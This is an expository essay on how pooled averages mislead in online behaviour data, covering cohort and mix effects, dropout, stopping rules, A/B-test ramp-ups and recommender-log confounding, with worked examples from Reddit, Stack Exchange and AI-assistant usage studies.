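A behaviour log records when users first acted but not why they came, so joining date is often the first grouping an analyst can try. Cohort analysis sorts users by joining date and follows each group over time. Sociologists, economists and medical researchers used it long before anyone applied it to websites. The idea is that people who join at the same time meet the same version of a site, with the same features, rules and crowd, so they are easier to compare with one another than with people who joined years earlier.

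Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2015), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, grouped users of Reddit, where people submit links or texts and comment on each other's submissions, into cohorts by the calendar year of their first post. The data included 1.17 billion comments and 114 million submissions from October 2007 to December 2014, after removing posts by deleted users and by accounts with bot-like names. The averages for each month cover only active users, meaning those who posted at least once that month. In December 2014 that was 2.7 million of the 16.2 million users who had ever posted.

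### Comment length on Reddit

Part of their table of average comment lengths looks like this. It gives no unit, but characters seem likely.

| Joined | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 or earlier | 223 | 233 | 241 | 244 |
| 2008 | 204 | 211 | 221 | 225 |
| 2009 | 189 | 199 | 212 | 214 |
| 2010 | 184 | 184 | 197 | 199 |
| 2011 | – | 167 | 173 | 177 |
| 2012 | – | – | 167 | 167 |
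| 2013 | – | – | – | 164 |
| All users | 193 | 182 | 178 | 174 |

Between 2010 and 2013, the pooled average fell by 19, but the average for each of the four cohorts present in 2010 rose by 15 to 25. A manager who saw only the bottom row might conclude that users were losing interest and look for ways to get them to write more.

We can estimate ranges for the within-group effect and the mix effect even without the cohorts' shares. With the 2010 shares as weights, the within-group effect is an average of four rises between 15 and 25, so it is also between 15 and 25. Since the pooled change is −19, the mix effect is between −34 and −44.

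Three of the seven cohorts did not exist in 2010, so that mix effect includes the arrival of new groups as well as a shift in shares like the one in experiments whose traffic split changes by day. The new cohorts have no 2010 average, so an analyst can't calculate the within-group effect with the 2013 shares. The pooled figures for 2010 and 2013 describe different populations, because most of the 2013 users joined after the 2010 figure was measured.

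The table also sets a minimum for the newcomers' share of comments. In 2013 the four older cohorts averaged 199 or more and the three newer ones 177 or less. The older cohorts had once written all the comments, but their share must have fallen below a third for the pooled average to be as low as 174. For example, the pooled average would be 174 if they wrote 15% of the comments at an average length of 210 and the newer cohorts wrote 85% at 168. A change of this size is not surprising, because Reddit was growing exponentially at the time.

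The reversal is less consistent outside these years. The paper's abstract describes the pooled average as falling over any fixed period, but it rose from 204 to 208 between 2008 and 2009 and from 174 to 176 between 2013 and 2014. The 2009 cohort's average also fell from 201 in its first year to 189 in its second before it started to climb, which fits the abrupt early drop that Barbosa and colleagues describe.

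The pooled average correctly describes the comments on Reddit in a given year, but the cohort figures are better for judging whether people write less as they stay, and it appears that they don't. Barbosa and colleagues suggest that newcomers may write short comments because they copy what they find, noting that each cohort's average in its first month is close to the site's average in the month before. Reddit users have also suggested that the site's points system rewards writing many short comments over a few long ones. The researchers think the existing data could test this second explanation, but they did not do so.

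### When less active users leave

Splitting users by cohort may not be enough to show whether people post more the longer they stay. Posts per active user rose for the first few years and then levelled off in mid-2011 when plotted by calendar month, but kept rising when plotted by tenure. The average also rises with tenure inside each cohort, which seems to confirm that people post more over time. Later cohorts level off lower than earlier ones and show no sign of catching up.

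Barbosa and colleagues then divided each cohort by the number of years between a user's first and last post. Users who left early had posted less often from the beginning. Those who stayed longest started at a high rate and either kept it up or slowed slightly. The cohort's average therefore rose because its less active members left, not because individual users posted more often over time.

A dropout effect is a change in an average caused by some users leaving the data. Suppose 100 people join in the same month, and half of them post twice a month while the other half post ten times. The average is six. If all the light users leave within a year, the average rises to ten, although nobody has changed their habits. Grouping users by when they joined doesn't prevent this, because the light and heavy users joined together. The same effect can occur over a few minutes, when users drop out of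 a session.

Comment length behaved differently. In each cohort, users who wrote longer comments tended to leave sooner, which should have lowered the average length. The average rose anyway, including among users who stayed for the same number of years, so dropout can't explain the rise. This is fairly good evidence that people write longer comments over time, but it isn't conclusive because these are still group averages. If users who write long comments contributed a growing share of their group's comments, the average would rise even if nobody started writing longer ones. Comparing each user's later comments with their earlier ones would rule that out.

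Barbosa and colleagues also found that the number of comments users wrote per submission rose in the pooled data, in the cohorts and among users who stayed equally long. Since long-staying users posted at a steady rate overall, the researchers infer that these users were replacing submissions with comments, perhaps because a larger site offers more to comment on.

The study offers several possible reasons why later cohorts post less, without choosing between them. People who find a site early may be unusually keen on it. Reddit's many small communities may also keep casual users who would once have left, while giving them less to respond to. Or newer users may mostly read and vote. This last idea is hard to check because Reddit publishes only vote totals, without names or times, so people who vote but never post are missing from the data.

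Because the averages include only active users, they leave out months in which a user posts nothing. Someone who posts ten times in January, nothing in February and ten times in March averages ten, so a user who posts in fewer and fewer months can look steady. Barbosa and colleagues warn against applying their results to questions about all users. They also treat each account as one person, although some people open an account for a single conversation and then abandon it, which makes them look like light users who left.

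### Joining date, tenure and calendar date

Cohort figures would be hard to interpret even if nobody ever left, because the calendar date is always the joining date plus tenure. For example, someone who joined Reddit in 2010 and has been there for three years is writing in 2013. Comment length might depend on all three, since experience may change how people write, different years may attract different people, and changes to the site may affect everyone at once. But an analyst can't vary one while holding the other two fixed. Social scientists call this the age-period-cohort problem, where "age" corresponds to tenure and "period" to calendar date.

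The Reddit table shows how much room this leaves. Between 2010 and 2013 a cohort's average rose by about 7 a year, and in 2013 each cohort wrote on average about 12 less than the one that had joined a year earlier. Two formulas describe these trends:

A: length = 204 + 7 × (calendar year − 2010) − 12 × (joining year − 2008)

B: length = 204 + 12 × (years of tenure − 2) − 5 × (calendar year − 2010)

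For the 2010 cohort in 2013, A and B both give 201, close to the actual 199. They also agree for every other cohort and year, because tenure is the calendar year minus the joining year. But they explain the data differently. In A, experience has no effect. Everyone's comments get a little longer each year, and each new cohort consists of people who write shorter ones. In B, the cohorts are all alike, so Reddit was not attracting terser people. People write much longer comments as they gain experience, while something about the site makes everyone's comments shorter each year.

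There are infinitely many such formulas. For any number k, an analyst can add k to the yearly effect of tenure and k to that of joining date, and subtract k from that of calendar date. The predictions stay the same because

k × tenure + k × joining date − k × calendar date = 0

A person's tenure and calendar time increase together, so a steady change in their behaviour could come from either. Collecting more data of the same kind, or following the same people for longer, will not separate the two.

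This ambiguity affects only the linear part of each effect. Sudden changes are easier to attribute. In each cohort, comment length dropped soon after users joined, at the same tenure but on different dates, which suggests an effect of tenure. If a redesign changed every cohort's behaviour in the same week, that would suggest an effect of calendar time. To separate steady trends, an analyst needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that the site did not change in ways that matter, or that people who joined a month apart are alike. A company with a waiting list could make the second assumption true by admitting people in random order. Differences between cohorts on the same day would then reflect tenure, provided that dropout had not made the remaining users differ between cohorts.

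### Cohorts of AI assistant users

Companies that run AI assistants now publish figures by sign-up date or tenure, and the same difficulties apply to them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use. More than two thirds of that growth occurred within sign-up cohorts, and the rest came from new users with more personal interests. The within-group effect and the mix effect both raised the non-work share, so there is no reversal.

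A change within a cohort doesn't necessarily mean that its individual members changed, though. If people who used ChatGPT mainly for work left sooner than others, or moved their work to another product, the personal share of their cohort's messages would rise even if nobody developed new interests.

Grouping users by when they joined also doesn't show why their activity changes. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the research, says that cohorts become more active over time and attributes this to improved models and newly discovered uses. A better model reaches every cohort on the same date, whereas discovering uses for it takes time on the platform, so steadily rising cohort curves can't show how much each contributes.

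The Economic Index report *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compares users of Anthropic's assistant Claude by how long ago they signed up, using data from one week of February 2026. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. Comparing users with the same kinds of task reduced this gap to about 3 points, and also controlling for the model, type of use and country raised it to about 4.

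Anthropic considers this consistent with people learning by doing. That may be right, but in a single week of data, everyone with a longer tenure also joined earlier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of experience from that of being an early adopter. The controls rule out the simplest alternative, that experienced users bring easier tasks, but they don't account for people who gave up on Claude because it wasn't working for them and so are missing from the longer-tenured group. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and hopes to separate the explanations with later data.

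The findings on personal use can both be true because ChatGPT's cohorts were followed over time, while Claude's were compared on one date. Personal use rose within the ChatGPT cohorts, and it was lower among Claude's long-standing users than among its newer ones. If each new cohort starts out with more personal use than the last, every user can drift towards personal use while the oldest users remain the least personal. An analyst who read the Claude figures as one person's path over a year could therefore conclude that a user's personal use falls when it is rising.

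Averages that follow accounts from the day they open can still mislead. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample covers accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity up to the end of May. Only accounts opened by the end of November could have reached six months, so the later figures are based on fewer sign-up dates than the earlier ones. OpenAI excludes accounts that sent nothing in their first 28 days, but does not say in its notes whether people who stopped later count as zeros. If they are left out of the average, their departure could explain some or all of the 50% increase. The number of tasks tried is a running total, which can't fall, so it would grow even for people whose habits stayed the same.

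*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) is more explicit about inactivity. It tracks organisations by the number of weeks since they adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the company version of ChatGPT, and records a zero for any week in which an open workspace had no activity. A customer that loses interest therefore lowers the average, as it should. Organisations leave the data only when their workspace closes, so some dropout is still possible.

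Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) handle selection best in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They followed 11,905 users between April and September 2024, excluding anyone who had used Copilot in the three months before, so that nearly all would be new. They divided each user's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Both figures come from the same people, so dropout can't create a difference between them. For the pooled trends, they drew a separate random sample of about 1,000 conversations a day.

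In the pooled data, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, and users' sentences became about 50% longer. Individual users changed much less. Their sentences grew by 6–10%, and few of their purposes shifted consistently. These figures do not cover exactly the same intervals, but Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the pooled changes were about three times as large as the individual ones. Messages per conversation rose in the pooled data but fell among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days. This is not a full reversal, because the paper reports a significant fall in only that one of its three activity groups.

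Copilot users also tried roughly 10–30% fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. This is consistent with the doubling OpenAI reported, because a person can settle into a few favourite uses while the total number they have ever tried keeps growing.

To find out where the pooled trends came from, Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people who had used Copilot on no more than four days by when they started. Later starters differed from earlier ones in the same direction as the pooled trends. Experience can hardly explain this, because these users had so little. But they joined and used Copilot at nearly the same time, so either different people were arriving or Copilot had changed for everyone.

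Longer-term users help decide between the two explanations. If changes to Copilot had altered everyone's behaviour, these users should have changed too, unless their growing experience offset the effect. Experience could plausibly do this for sentence length, since people may learn that short requests work. It is harder to see why it would offset a general move from looking up facts to generating text. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that newcomers with different habits drive the pooled trends, which seems the more likely explanation.

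Hicke and Tomlinson's result differs from the one for ChatGPT, where most of the growth in personal use occurred within cohorts. The studies covered different products, periods and measures, so both results may be right. The ChatGPT cohorts could also lose members over time, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson compared each person with themselves. But they averaged those comparisons across many people, and they note that opposite changes among users may have cancelled out.

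## Trends within a session, and users who stop early

Dropout can also distort averages within a session. Most sessions have only one or two actions, so an average for the fifth action covers only the minority of users who got that far.

### Ex-convicts and the dropout effect

A well-known illustration of the dropout effect comes from prisons. The longer people have been out of prison, the lower the rate at which they reoffend, which suggests that they settle down with time. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, show that the rate could fall even if nobody settled down. In their example, 80% of the people released reoffend at a constant rate of 0.06 and the other 20% at a constant rate of 0.01. If the unit of time is a month, then each month about 6% and 1% of those who have not yet reoffended do so:

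| Months since release | High-risk share of those who have not reoffended | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 53% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 25% | 2.2% |
| 75 | 9% | 1.4% |

After 75 months, 99% of the high-risk group have reoffended and left the data, so the pooled rate is close to the low-risk group's. The within-group effect is zero, so the whole decline is a mix effect.

Vaupel and Yashin offer this as one possible explanation of the real figures. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, retells the example and concludes that the calming effect of time is an illusion. That goes too far, because the pooled rate would also fall if each person became less likely to reoffend. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need information from before release, such as earlier convictions, that separates the high-risk people from the rest.

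Goods can drop out of an average too. Vaupel and Yashin imagine an anthropologist who sees the price of tomatoes fall over a market day, although tomatoes don't lose their flavour that fast. The price falls because buyers take the best ones first.

### Answers on Stack Exchange

On Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can accept one answer as the most helpful. *Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production* (Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues, 2017) studied how acceptance changes over a session, using data on 9.6 million questions from August 2008 to September 2014. The study kept only questions with at least two answers, because an asker may accept a lone answer only because there is no alternative.

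When all sessions are pooled, answers written later in a session are more likely to be accepted. Among sessions with the same number of answers, the trend reverses. In four-answer sessions, askers accepted about 36% of the first answers and less than 33.5% of the last. The last answer in a session was also about 20% shorter than the first and had about 10% fewer links and lines of code.

Alipourfard and colleagues, whose automatic search for reversals also picked out this one, explain it by counting the sessions of each length:

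| Answers in the session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data points (millions) | 7.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If each data point is a session, as their text says, single-answer sessions supply 56% of first answers and none of the second answers. Two-answer sessions supply 46% of second answers and none of the third, and so on. The data points may instead be answers, in which case single-answer sessions supply about 78% of first answers. That is closer to the 73% of sessions that Ferrara and colleagues report as having only one answer. Either way, single-answer sessions supply more than half of the answers averaged at the first position and none at later positions.

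The average rises as short sessions drop out because answers in short sessions are less likely to be accepted. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that this is because experienced users write more answers per session. Even in single-answer sessions, askers accepted about 39% of answers from the longest-standing users but only 22% from those active for less than six months.

This example uses invented acceptance rates to show how the two effects combine. Suppose there are only 7.2 million single-answer sessions, with a 30% acceptance rate, and 2.6 million two-answer sessions, in which the rate falls from 34% for the first answer to 32% for the second. The pooled rate rises by about 0.9 points, from 31.1% for first answers to 32% for second answers, because removing the single-answer sessions raises it by 2.9 points and the decline within the two-answer sessions lowers it by only 2.

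### Facebook feeds and repeated messages

Kooti, Subbian and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Short-term Changes in Online Activity Sessions*, measured how long people looked at each story in their Facebook feed. They studied only people who had chosen to see the newest stories first, because Facebook normally puts the stories it expects a user to like best at the top, which could by itself make people lose interest further down. According to Lerman, the average time per story rises during a session when all sessions are pooled, but falls among sessions of the same length, whether 10, 20, 30 or 40 minutes. People with short sessions read faster from the start, so the later averages include mostly slower readers.

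Lerman suggests that people start to skim as a session goes on. But Kooti and colleagues found that later in a session, users come across more stories they have already seen. The time per story drops sharply at the very end, and the researchers suspect that users reach familiar stories, scroll past a few more to check that nothing new is left, and then stop. If so, running out of new stories causes both the fast scrolling and the end of the session. Similarly, in a pilot study for *Yourfeed* (2022), a research tool that imitates a social media feed, 876 recruited participants spent the most time on the top item and the least on the bottom one.

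Pooled data can also wrongly suggest that repeating a message stops working or even puts people off. Hodas and Lerman (2013), in *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, followed about 2,000 links on Twitter over three weeks in 2010. Across all users, the chance of passing on a link rose with the first few times it appeared in someone's feed and then levelled off. On the news site Digg, it eventually fell. Among users who follow similar numbers of accounts, however, each further exposure makes sharing more likely. The pooled pattern differs because people who receive a link many times tend to follow many accounts, and their feeds are so full that they miss much of what arrives. *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion* (Hodas and Lerman, 2012) found that the chance of retweeting a link after a single exposure falls steadily with the number of accounts a user follows.

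More recent data from the Chinese platform WeChat seem to contradict this. *Spreading dynamics of information on online social networks* (Meng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examined 182 widely forwarded messages from 2019. For 55% of them, the forwarding rate peaked at the second or third exposure. The researchers argue that repetition makes a message seem more important, but also suggests that friends have already seen it. This is plausible, and their model fits the data well. However, they calculate the rate at each exposure only among people who have not yet forwarded the message. The keenest forwarders leave this group early, as the high-risk ex-convicts do, so the rate would eventually fall even if nobody's willingness changed. The initial rise is better evidence of a real response, because losing the keenest people can only lower the rate.

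### How a stopping rule can create a decline

The number of accounts a Twitter user follows is mostly fixed before a link reaches them, but a session's length depends on when the user stops, which may depend on how the session is going. Grouping sessions by length can therefore create a false trend.

Suppose that the users of a site succeed at half of everything they try there. They never improve or get tired, and they quit at their first failure. With 800 users, the sessions look like this:

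| Session length | Users | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 400 | Failure | – | – |
| Two actions | 200 | Success | Failure | – |
| Three actions | 100 | Success | Success | Failure |
| Four or more | 100 | Success | Success | Success |
| Pooled success rate | | 50% of 800 | 50% of 400 | 50% of 200 |

The pooled rate is flat at 50%, which correctly describes these users' performance. Yet every three-action session consists of two successes followed by a failure. An analyst who grouped the sessions by length would see performance drop sharply at the end of each session. Longer sessions would also appear to start better than single-action ones, as they do on Stack Exchange, even though the users are all alike.

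Comparing each person's first and second attempts would not help. Everyone who tried a second time had succeeded the first time, and only half succeeded again, so their success rate appears to drop from 100% to 50%.

A much weaker rule can produce a decline of a realistic size. Suppose askers accept 35% of answers whatever their position in the session, and users stop after 51% of their unsuccessful answers and 48% of their successful ones. In four-answer sessions, the acceptance rate would be about 36% for each of the first three answers and 34% for the last. That drop is about as large as the one on Stack Exchange, although the decline there seems more gradual. A rule that depended on the last few results could spread the drop over several answers.

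On Stack Exchange, though, users often have to decide whether to stop before they know if an answer will be accepted. The asker has to read the answers and perhaps try them, and may accept one long after its author's session has ended. Some acceptances probably arrive in time, since a session can include breaks of up to 100 minutes. But users generally can't follow the rule in the example, so it is a less likely explanation for the fall in acceptance.

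Even if users learn whether an answer was accepted only after they stop, the same cause can both lower the acceptance rate of their last answer and end the session. Suppose half of the questions are hard, and they come up in random order. Askers accept 40% of answers to easy questions and 30% of answers to hard ones, and users lose patience and stop after their first hard question. Every three-answer session then consists of two easy questions followed by a hard one, with acceptance rates of 40%, 40% and 30%. The pooled rate stays at 35%, and nobody has become worse at answering. Being called to dinner could have a similar effect if it makes someone rush an answer and then leave. Session length is a collider here, because it depends both on how many answers a user has written and on whatever made them stop.

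Fatigue can also be a shared cause, since tired people may write worse answers and be more likely to stop. If they get more tired with each answer, the decline is real, but grouping by session length may exaggerate it. The same would apply if users started with the questions they knew best, except that a rest would not help them.

### Evidence that could separate fatigue from stopping

Ferrara and colleagues suspect mental fatigue, loss of attention or boredom, and they point out that new and experienced users decline at similar rates. The similar rates suggest that experience offers little protection, but they would also appear if both kinds of user stopped for similar reasons. Shuffling the order of actions within sessions removes such declines whether fatigue or a stopping rule caused them.

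Analysts can instead group users by something settled before the session begins. Alipourfard and colleagues also found a reversal when they grouped answers by the author's reputation, a score earned from votes and accepted answers. Since reputation mostly predates the session, the stopping rule in the example could not have created this decline. But a user can reach the same score with a few excellent answers or many ordinary ones. If people who write many ordinary answers also have longer sessions, they will write a larger share of the later answers and lower the acceptance rate there. Grouping by users' acceptance rates in earlier sessions would be a better test.

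*Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (Singer, Ferrara and colleagues, 2016) analysed about 40 million comments from April 2015. Its statistical model gave each user a separate baseline and controlled for session length. Each successive comment in a session was about 2% shorter than the last and received about 6% fewer replies. With separate baselines, stable differences between users are unlikely to explain these declines. However, the baselines don't adjust for why a user stopped when they did, and controlling for session length can introduce the same bias as grouping by it.

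Singer and colleagues also found that longer sessions started with longer and more complex comments. Users may begin with more energy when they plan to write a lot, or a successful first comment may encourage them to continue. Singer and colleagues prefer the first explanation, because replies take time to arrive and the length and complexity of a comment don't depend on how others react to it. This counts against the idea that users decide when to stop based on a comment's success, but not against other causes that affect both the comment and the length of the session. For example, someone in a hurry may write a short comment and then leave.

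People may also do different things later in a session. Singer and colleagues did not distinguish between comments that open a discussion and replies further down. *Twitter session analytics* found that later in a session, people prefer replying and retweeting to composing original messages, and their messages get shorter. A user who writes one long comment and then briefly answers three replies to it is not necessarily performing worse.

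Stopping rules of this kind occur in practice. Agarwal, Burghardt and Lerman (2017), in *On Quitting*, studied more than 3 million rounds of Axon, an online game that 854,000 people played in the spring of 2012. Players were more likely to quit after scoring much higher than in the previous round. Average scores rose gradually over a session and, as a result of this quitting pattern, jumped in the last round. An analyst who took the jump for a sudden gain in skill would make the same mistake as in the stopping-rule example, but in the opposite direction.

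This rule also affected an earlier finding from the same data that players did better if they spread their first ten games over more than a day. Those players must have had at least two sessions, so their ten games were likely to include more of the high scores that end a session. Agarwal and colleagues report that the benefit of spreading out the games mostly disappears once they account for sessions. The score curves for sessions of different lengths overlapped except in the last round. Leaving out the last answer would also be a useful check on the Stack Exchange data, because a stopping rule that depended only on the latest answer could not produce a decline among the earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues could not determine how much exhaustion contributed to their results.

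Fatigue is easier to isolate when people don't choose when to stop. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) is a study of nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift worked alongside others who had just started, and the system assigned calls to both almost at random. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4 calls for the second. Before they had access to the data, the researchers fixed their analysis and their hypotheses, which were that tired nurses would rate cases as more urgent and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of problem.

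Neither prediction held up in this comparison or in one between calls before and after breaks. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no difference as under the predicted effect. But the researchers had found a pattern by time of day in their pilot data that could have been mistaken for fatigue. They distrusted it because different kinds of patient may call at different times, just as different kinds of question may come up later in a Stack Exchange session.

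This is good evidence against a large effect of fatigue on these nurses' ratings, but it can't show whether volunteers write worse answers as an evening goes on. Nurses are trained for long shifts, and a rating can stay the same while other aspects of the work suffer. Still, the study makes fatigue a less obvious explanation for a drop of a few percentage points over four answers, especially when most people stop after one.

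Ferrara and colleagues propose tools that would suggest a break when a user's performance declines. Before building one, a site could pay volunteers to answer a fixed batch of questions in random order, with no option to stop early. Hard questions would be equally likely at every position, and the average at each position would include every volunteer. If later answers were still worse, position in the session would be the cause, and the site could test whether a break helps.

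## When the platform decides who sees what

The platform decides what users see on a site. It may show a new design to 1% of visitors on Friday and 50% on Saturday, or recommend the same few films to almost everyone. Either choice can create a mix effect in the data, even if users' habits stay the same.

### Experiments with a changing traffic split

Companies test changes to a website with controlled experiments (A/B tests), randomly assigning visitors to the current version or a new one. Because a new version may have bugs, they often do a ramp-up, showing it to a few people first and increasing its share if nothing goes wrong. In *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009) warn from experience at Microsoft that a ramp-up makes it easy to pick the worse version. In their simplified example, a site has a million visitors a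 day and counts how many convert, or take a desired action such as buying something.

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Friday (split 99% to 1%) | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) |
| Saturday (split 50% to 50%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) |
| Both days | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new version has a higher conversion rate than the current version on both days but a lower one in the pooled total. Visitors convert about half as often on Saturday, and 98% of the new version's visitors came that day, compared with 34% of the current version's. When each day is weighted by its share of the current version's visitors, the within-group effect (higher conversion on each day) is +0.25 percentage points and the mix effect (a larger share of Saturday visitors) is −0.71.

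The site assigned visitors at random on each day, but their chance of seeing the new version changed from one day to the next, so in the combined data the two versions had different proportions of visitors from each day. Keeping the same split on both days, even 99% to 1%, would have made those proportions equal and prevented the reversal.

A changing traffic split can also distort a result without reversing it. Optimizely, which sells software for experiments, gives an example in which the current version converts 10% of visitors in November and 20% in December, while the new version converts 20% and 30%. If the new version gets half of the traffic in November but a quarter in December, and total traffic stays the same, the pooled rates are 16% and 23%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points in each month to about 7 overall.

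Some companies use a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that sends more visitors to whichever version seems to be winning so that fewer people see the worse one. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a marketing test in which the algorithm moved almost all traffic to message A after the eighth day because A had the higher running average, although B did better on most days. The test then had little power to correct the mistake because so little traffic went to B.

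### Two remedies and their costs

Analysts can correct for a changing split by comparing the versions within each period of constant split and then combining the periods with common weights. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) weights each period by its share of all visitors, whichever version they saw. In the two-day example, each day gets a weight of one half:

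New version: 0.5 × 2.30% + 0.5 × 1.20% = 1.75%

Current version: 0.5 × 2.02% + 0.5 × 1.00% = 1.51%

This is the adjustment formula with the period as the confounder. The analyst doesn't need to know why Saturday's visitors convert less, because assignment was random within each day.

This weighting adds noise, because Friday's rate for the new version gets half of the weight but rests on only 230 conversions. If visitors behave independently, the standard error of the 0.24-point lead is about 0.08 points. Discarding Friday's ramp-up data leaves a lead of 0.20 points on Saturday, with a standard error of about 0.02 points. That estimate is more precise even though it ignores half of the visitors, but it applies only to Saturdays.

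Discarding the ramp-up data can also leave an unrepresentative set of users. The Google post simulates two million visitors to a fantasy football site. Frequent users tend to arrive early in the week and convert more often with the new version, while infrequent users convert more often with the current one. The new version goes to 10% of newly arriving users in the first half of the week and 50% in the second half, and everyone keeps the version they are first given.

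| Analysis | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Constant split, for comparison | 3.90% | 3.71% |
| Ramp-up, pooled | 3.62% | 3.95% |
| Ramp-up, second half only | 4.83% | 4.06% |
| Ramp-up, common weights | 3.89% | 3.73% |

Pooling the data makes the wrong version look better. Data from the second half alone favour the right version but show a lead about four times too large, because most of the frequent users had already arrived. Using common weights for both versions gives nearly the same answer as a constant split. According to the post, this is not Simpson's paradox, since neither version is better for both kinds of user.

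*Online Experiments* (Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker, 2010) describes a test in which both versions shared a cache, a store of ready-made results. The version with more traffic filled most of it, which made the other version slower. A comparison at 99% to 1% may therefore be unfair even within a single day. But *Just Ramp-up* (2024) finds that when users influence one another, combining ramp-up stages with different splits reduces bias, because it reveals how outcomes change as more people get the new version. Its mathematical analysis assumes that users would otherwise respond in the same way at every stage, which is not true of Friday and Saturday in the example. If a site has time, the safest course is probably a short ramp-up to catch bugs, then a constant, equal split for whole weeks.

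Correct weights may not be enough for bandits, which can change the split with every visitor. In the football simulation, a bandit that ignored the difference between frequent and infrequent users usually picked the wrong version and produced fewer conversions than an ordinary test in 267 of 300 runs. Adjusting for arrival time afterwards can correct the estimate but can't recover those lost conversions. Optimizely says that handling changes over time that affect one version more than another remains an open problem.

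Even a constant split needs checking. Kohavi and colleagues found that one test of the search engine Bing had assigned all of Microsoft's internal traffic to the current version. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes an advertising test in which people with a low baseline conversion rate were more likely to be in the group that got the new algorithm, despite random assignment. Overall conversion was similar in both groups, but when the analysts split people by baseline rate, it was higher with the new algorithm. The test covered only a few campaigns and a limited set of participants, so the imbalance is not very surprising.

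### Recommendation logs

Recommendation systems seldom show people a random selection of items. Yet researchers usually compare new systems offline, using logs from an old one, which *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes as the dominant method. They typically hide a fifth of users' ratings, train each model on the rest, and test how high it ranks the hidden items that users liked. Because users mostly rate what they have seen, a model can score well by favouring the same items as the old system.

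Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, argue that the old system is a confounder because it influences both which items users see and the feedback that researchers use to score new models. They propose a stratified evaluation with four steps:

1. Estimate each item's propensity, the chance that the old system showed it to a user. Public datasets don't record this, so they infer it from the item's number of ratings, n, as proportional to n^((γ+1)/2). They fit γ separately for each dataset and assume that an item's propensity is the same for every user.
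2. Divide the test ratings into those of items with low propensity and those of items with high propensity.
3. Score each model separately on the two groups.
4. Average the two scores, weighting each by its group's share of the test ratings.

The data cover films from MovieLens and Netflix, songs from Yahoo, and coats from a simulated online shop. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model puts items that users liked near the top. Each row compares a different pair of models.

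| Dataset | High-propensity items (share of ratings) | Ordinary score | Low-propensity items | High-propensity items | Stratified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 4 of 3,449 (1%) | 0.373 v 0.369 | 0.339 v 0.350 | 0.695 v 0.418 | 0.344 v 0.351 |
| Netflix | 18 of 3,962 (10%) | 0.269 v 0.263 | 0.236 v 0.242 | 0.271 v 0.229 | 0.239 v 0.241 |
| Yahoo | 5 of 1,000 (8%) | 0.270 v 0.266 | 0.218 v 0.250 | 0.622 v 0.330 | 0.249 v 0.256 |
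| Coat | 5 of 286 (7%) | 0.245 v 0.244 | 0.199 v 0.215 | 0.612 v 0.434 | 0.227 v 0.230 |

In each pair, the first model has the higher ordinary score and the second has the higher stratified score. For Yahoo and Coat, these rankings can be checked against ratings that some users gave to items picked at random. The second model did better on those ratings in both datasets.

Besides these illustrative pairs, Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 models, many of them the same method at different sizes. They compared each ranking with the one from randomly picked items, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Stratifying raised τ from 0.62 to 0.71 for Yahoo and from 0.20 to 0.28 for Coat. The usual correction, which divides each rating's contribution by the item's propensity, reached only 0.64 and 0.23. The improvement from stratifying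 was less consistent when they scored only the top of each list. For the top 10 or 20 songs on Yahoo, stratifying made no significant difference.

The two groups of items favour different models, so these are not reversals in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. There is also no mix effect of the usual kind, since both models are tested on the same ratings. On MovieLens, four films with 1% of the ratings changed the winner, which could not have happened if the ordinary score simply weighted the groups by their share of ratings. It probably happened because the ordinary score ranks all of a user's items together and then averages over users, so a few widely seen films can matter far more than their share of ratings suggests.

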